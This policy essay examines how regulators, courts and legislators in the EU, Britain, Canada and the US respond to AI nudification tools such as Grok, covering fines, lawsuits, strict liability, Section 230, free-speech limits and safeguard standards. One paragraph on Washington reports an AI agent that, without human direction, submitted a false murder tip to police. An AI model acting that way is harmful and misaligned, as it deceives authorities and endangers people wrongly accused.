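Seck and Maier (2026) note in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* that inquiries into X began almost immediately under existing EU law. Britain's data-protection regulator followed on 3 February and Ireland's later that month. French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices on 3 February and summoned Musk to a hearing on 20 April, which he did not attend.

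Regulators take much longer to finish investigations than to open them. In mid-October, Ofcom (2026) was still publishing news of its Grok investigation, nine months after opening it. The Canadian Privacy Commissioner found in June that the safeguards remained unproven. His finding was useful to the public, but it cost the companies nothing directly because Canadian privacy law gives him no power to fine.

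Vergnolle sees the Commission's case as a test of the Digital Services Act. She argues that X should have included Grok in its risk reports because Grok is either part of X or a related system. If platforms can choose which services to include, she says, the reports lose much of their value. She also wonders whether Europe needed a new ban when it had not enforced the old rules.

She has a point about Grok, since a decision against X in the spring would have made clear to every large platform that an image generator belongs in its risk report. But the old rules on systemic risk apply only to the largest platforms and search engines, which leaves out nearly all nudifiers. The new ban therefore fills a gap, even if it was the wrong response to Grok.

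The Commission's earlier case against X suggests how long such decisions take. After a two-year investigation, the Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025 over matters unrelated to Grok, including misleading verification badges. If the Grok case also takes two years, it will end in January 2028. X has asked an EU court to annul the fine, and *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department is supporting X. A large firm backed by a friendly government can make enforcement expensive for a foreign regulator in a way that small firms cannot.

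New EU procedures might shorten some cases. The AI Office can make a firm's promises binding and fine it for breaking them. For example, it could bind an image-generator company to a promise to fix reported flaws within three days, without first proving a breach. If a firm defies a decision, the Office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of the firm's average daily turnover. It must also publish its decisions, so victims would not have to wait three months to learn of them, as they did with Apple's warning.

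### Firms that ignore the regulator

Small operators can resist more simply by not paying their fines. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online safety work, reports 31 fines on 11 providers under Britain's Online Safety Act, worth over £7 million. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of that amount.

Griffiths explains that early enforcement concentrated on small, risky services, nearly all of them abroad. Ofcom can go to court and send bailiffs if a company has property in Britain. Otherwise, it has to find out who owns the company, locate assets and hope that a foreign court will recognise a British judgment. Some operators set up in places that require little information about owners to avoid enforcement. Griffiths expects larger firms to pay more reliably.

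Ofcom's record is the clearest evidence that a firm's size affects how it responds to legal pressure, and this effect has little to do with how careful the firm is. xAI and a nudifier, a service that makes fake nude images of people, may both dislike a regulator, but xAI has customers, staff and bank accounts that the regulator can reach. However, Ofcom picked services it considered dangerous, so its record is weak evidence about ordinary small firms.

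If fines fail, Ofcom can ask a court to make payment companies, advertisers or internet providers cut a service off. At present it must show that the service is still breaking the rules, so a site can block British visitors for a while, or go offline, and return after the case has ended. Griffiths would like courts to be able to issue orders against sites that could easily come back, orders based on unpaid fines alone, and orders that automatically cover copies of a banned site at a new address. He also suggests letting Ofcom demand urgent temporary action without waiting for a court.

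Those changes would have helped against the nudifiers that reappeared under new names. The last one deserves more caution, because a regulator that can take a service offline in a day will sometimes choose the wrong one. Griffiths himself accepts that the power would need limits.

California tries to reach suppliers through lawsuits rather than a regulator. Under AB 621, in force since January 2026, victims and public prosecutors can sue a company that knowingly helps a deepfake pornography service to operate. The law presumes knowledge if the company is still providing its own service 30 days after receiving evidence, which makes it harder for a host to claim it did not know what its customer was doing.

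### Liability after harm

Lawsuits make a firm pay after the damage has happened. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI on 15 January over sexualised images of her. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March over abuse images that a Grok user made from their photographs, and the city of Baltimore sued under consumer protection law. In June Jess Asato, a British MP, brought a claim for misuse of private information. Vergnolle cites one complaint alleging that xAI left out "industry-standard guardrails".

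Victims usually sue for negligence, which requires showing that the company took less care than a reasonable firm would have. In Reuters' test, ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused requests that Grok accepted, which helps such a claim. But if competition made every firm drop its guardrails, the industry standard would fall too, and each firm could argue that its competitors were no more careful. American judges do not have to accept that defence. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case, a court found tugboat owners negligent for not carrying working radios, although few tugs had them.

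Under strict liability, a firm is liable however careful it has been, so the victim would not have to prove carelessness. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, compares it to the rule that the owner of a tiger pays for anyone the tiger hurts. He reports growing interest in the idea as AI companies warn of serious incidents. Strict liability also suits misuse cases because outsiders can see the picture a firm's system produced but not how many people the firm assigned to complaints. If damages depend on how long the picture circulated, the firm also saves money by responding quickly.

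Most victims never sue, so even a strictly liable firm would pay for only part of the harm. Fixed awards could make up the difference. The DEFIANCE Act, which the US Senate passed in January 2026, would let victims of sexual deepfakes claim $150,000 from whoever made or shared the deepfakes. If firms owed awards of that size and the average victim suffered $15,000 of harm, a firm sued by one in ten victims would pay an amount equal to the harm it had caused. If more victims sued, it would pay too much and might stop allowing harmless uses of image editing to avoid the risk.

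Strict liability also does less for victims if the firm has no money left to pay them. Shavell's judgment-proof problem became a practical one for the AI industry in October 2026, when Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, as Kahn's newsletter notes. American bankruptcy law normally pauses lawsuits against a bankrupt company, and people with unpaid injury claims then wait behind secured lenders.

Open-weight models are the other difficulty. Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source development. A developer that gives its model away earns nothing from people who misuse it and cannot stop them, so it will probably publish nothing if it must pay for every misuse. But if open-weight developers were exempt from all liability, a firm could escape responsibility by releasing its model instead of hosting it. One compromise would be to hold hosted services strictly liable but open-weight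 developers only for failures they could have prevented, such as leaving abuse material in the training data.

Kahn also suggests that strict liability might lead AI companies to enter their customers' businesses. A developer that has to pay for a deployer's carelessness may prefer to sell the finished product itself. One company would then handle all the safeguards, but there would be less business for small deployers, including careful ones.

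American claimants also face Section 230, a 1996 law written for message boards that protects websites from liability for content somebody else provides. The protection fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model generates the picture, but the user supplies the photograph and the request. Until higher courts settle whether the law applies, companies can argue that it protects them before a court considers how careful they were.

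### What Washington has done

In October 2026 the White House ordered Anthropic and other leading developers to disclose all known "rogue AI" incidents immediately and help the organisations affected. One of Anthropic's agents had submitted a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police, and the company told the authorities only months later, after finding the incident in old logs. According to Kahn, the order was the closest the administration had come to a mandate, although in June it had forced Anthropic to suspend a model. No person directed the agent to do harm, so these incidents were not misuse. Victims of misuse also need disclosure and help, but no federal order of this kind covers developers whose customers use AI to undress strangers in images.

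The administration has been more hostile to state laws. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act are obvious targets. The argument for a single national rule is reasonable, because a small firm can't easily follow fifty different ones. It is weaker where no national rule exists, and none covers most of what those two laws do.

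Several bills before Congress would create such rules. The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, would let people sue developers for defective design or failure to warn, as they can sue the maker of a faulty car. Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States on whom claimants could serve papers, which would address part of Griffiths' complaint. Another bill, by Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers of the most powerful models submit them for government testing or pay at least $1 million a day. Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

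### Free speech

American courts have blocked some deepfake laws. In August 2025 a federal judge, John Mendez, struck down California's AB 2839, which restricted deceptive election content, for violating free speech. He had already blocked a companion law that made platforms remove such content, because it conflicted with Section 230. Satirists had good reason to worry about the election rules, because parodies of candidates are deliberately fake and officials who can ban fakes may be tempted to start with those that mock them.

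The government has a stronger case for restricting sexual images of private people. The supreme courts of Vermont, Illinois, Minnesota and Indiana have all upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent, largely to protect privacy. A deepfake reveals no private fact, so defendants can argue that those rulings do not apply. In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated pictures that only appeared to show children, but it left in place a ban on altered pictures of real children. Whether a picture shows a real person therefore seems likely to matter a great deal.

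European lawmakers wrote their ban with a similar legal challenge in mind. It applies only to realistic images of identifiable people who have not consented, and exempts cartoons and other unrealistic art. This is narrower than many victims would like and leaves out the bikini pictures, but a broader law would protect fewer people if a court struck it down.

### Rules that suit the largest firms

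Opponents of AI regulation often accuse large developers of wanting rules to burden their rivals. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025, shortly after the company endorsed SB 53. In models of racing, firms also have an honest reason to want common rules, so an endorsement alone is not enough to support the accusation.

SB 53 fines only companies with over $500 million in revenue, so Anthropic was asking for a burden that its smaller rivals would escape. But it had already published a framework much like the one the law requires, which made compliance easier for Anthropic than for large rivals that had published less. Anthropic therefore had some self-interest in supporting the law, though its advantage came from having been careful first.

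Companies have also spent heavily to oppose regulation. Investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political group with over $100 million to oppose strict state laws, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Large developers therefore do not all have the same interests. A newcomer should be more worried by a rule that applies to firms of every size and requires a lot of paperwork. The EU's amendment tries to limit that burden by offering small firms simplified documents for high-risk systems, but it does not exempt them from the nudification ban.

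### Common standards for safeguards

Laws that require "adequate" or "state-of-the-art" safeguards need someone to define those terms. If each regulator defines them separately, a firm may not learn that its filter was inadequate until a regulator fines it. A shared standard would reduce that risk and would also keep "industry standard" from meaning whatever competitors currently do.

Regulators have several drafts to build on. In April 2024 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, along with much smaller firms such as Civitai and Stability AI, agreed to principles drawn up by the charity Thorn for keeping child abuse material out of generative AI. The principles cover training data, testing before release and action after release. The US standards agency, NIST, has drafted guidelines on misuse that include collecting information about misuse after release and responding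 to it. Britain's AI Security Institute has proposed that a developer state what its safeguards must achieve, gather evidence that they achieve it, and set out in advance how it will reassess them once the product is on sale.

These documents deal better with preventing misuse than with responding to it quickly. None sets a common deadline for fixing known flaws, and Amazon still sent NCMEC a million useless reports after signing the Thorn principles. A short standard for responses might require a monitored address for complaints, a time limit for switching off a feature that the firm cannot repair quickly, and a retest by someone outside the company. A five-person firm could do most of that, and an industry fund or a regulator could pay for the retest, which is the expensive part.

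X must report to Ofcom every quarter on how it handles user complaints about suspected hate and terrorist content. After the first report, Ofcom found that X had become faster, but Ofcom was still seriously concerned about how effectively X removed illegal material, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). A target for speed alone gives a firm a reason to close complaints quickly, so a regulator also has to check a sample of the decisions. In September, Ofcom (2026) told platforms they had only weeks left to introduce measures against intimate images and deepfakes, and it could ask for the same quarterly figures on that material.
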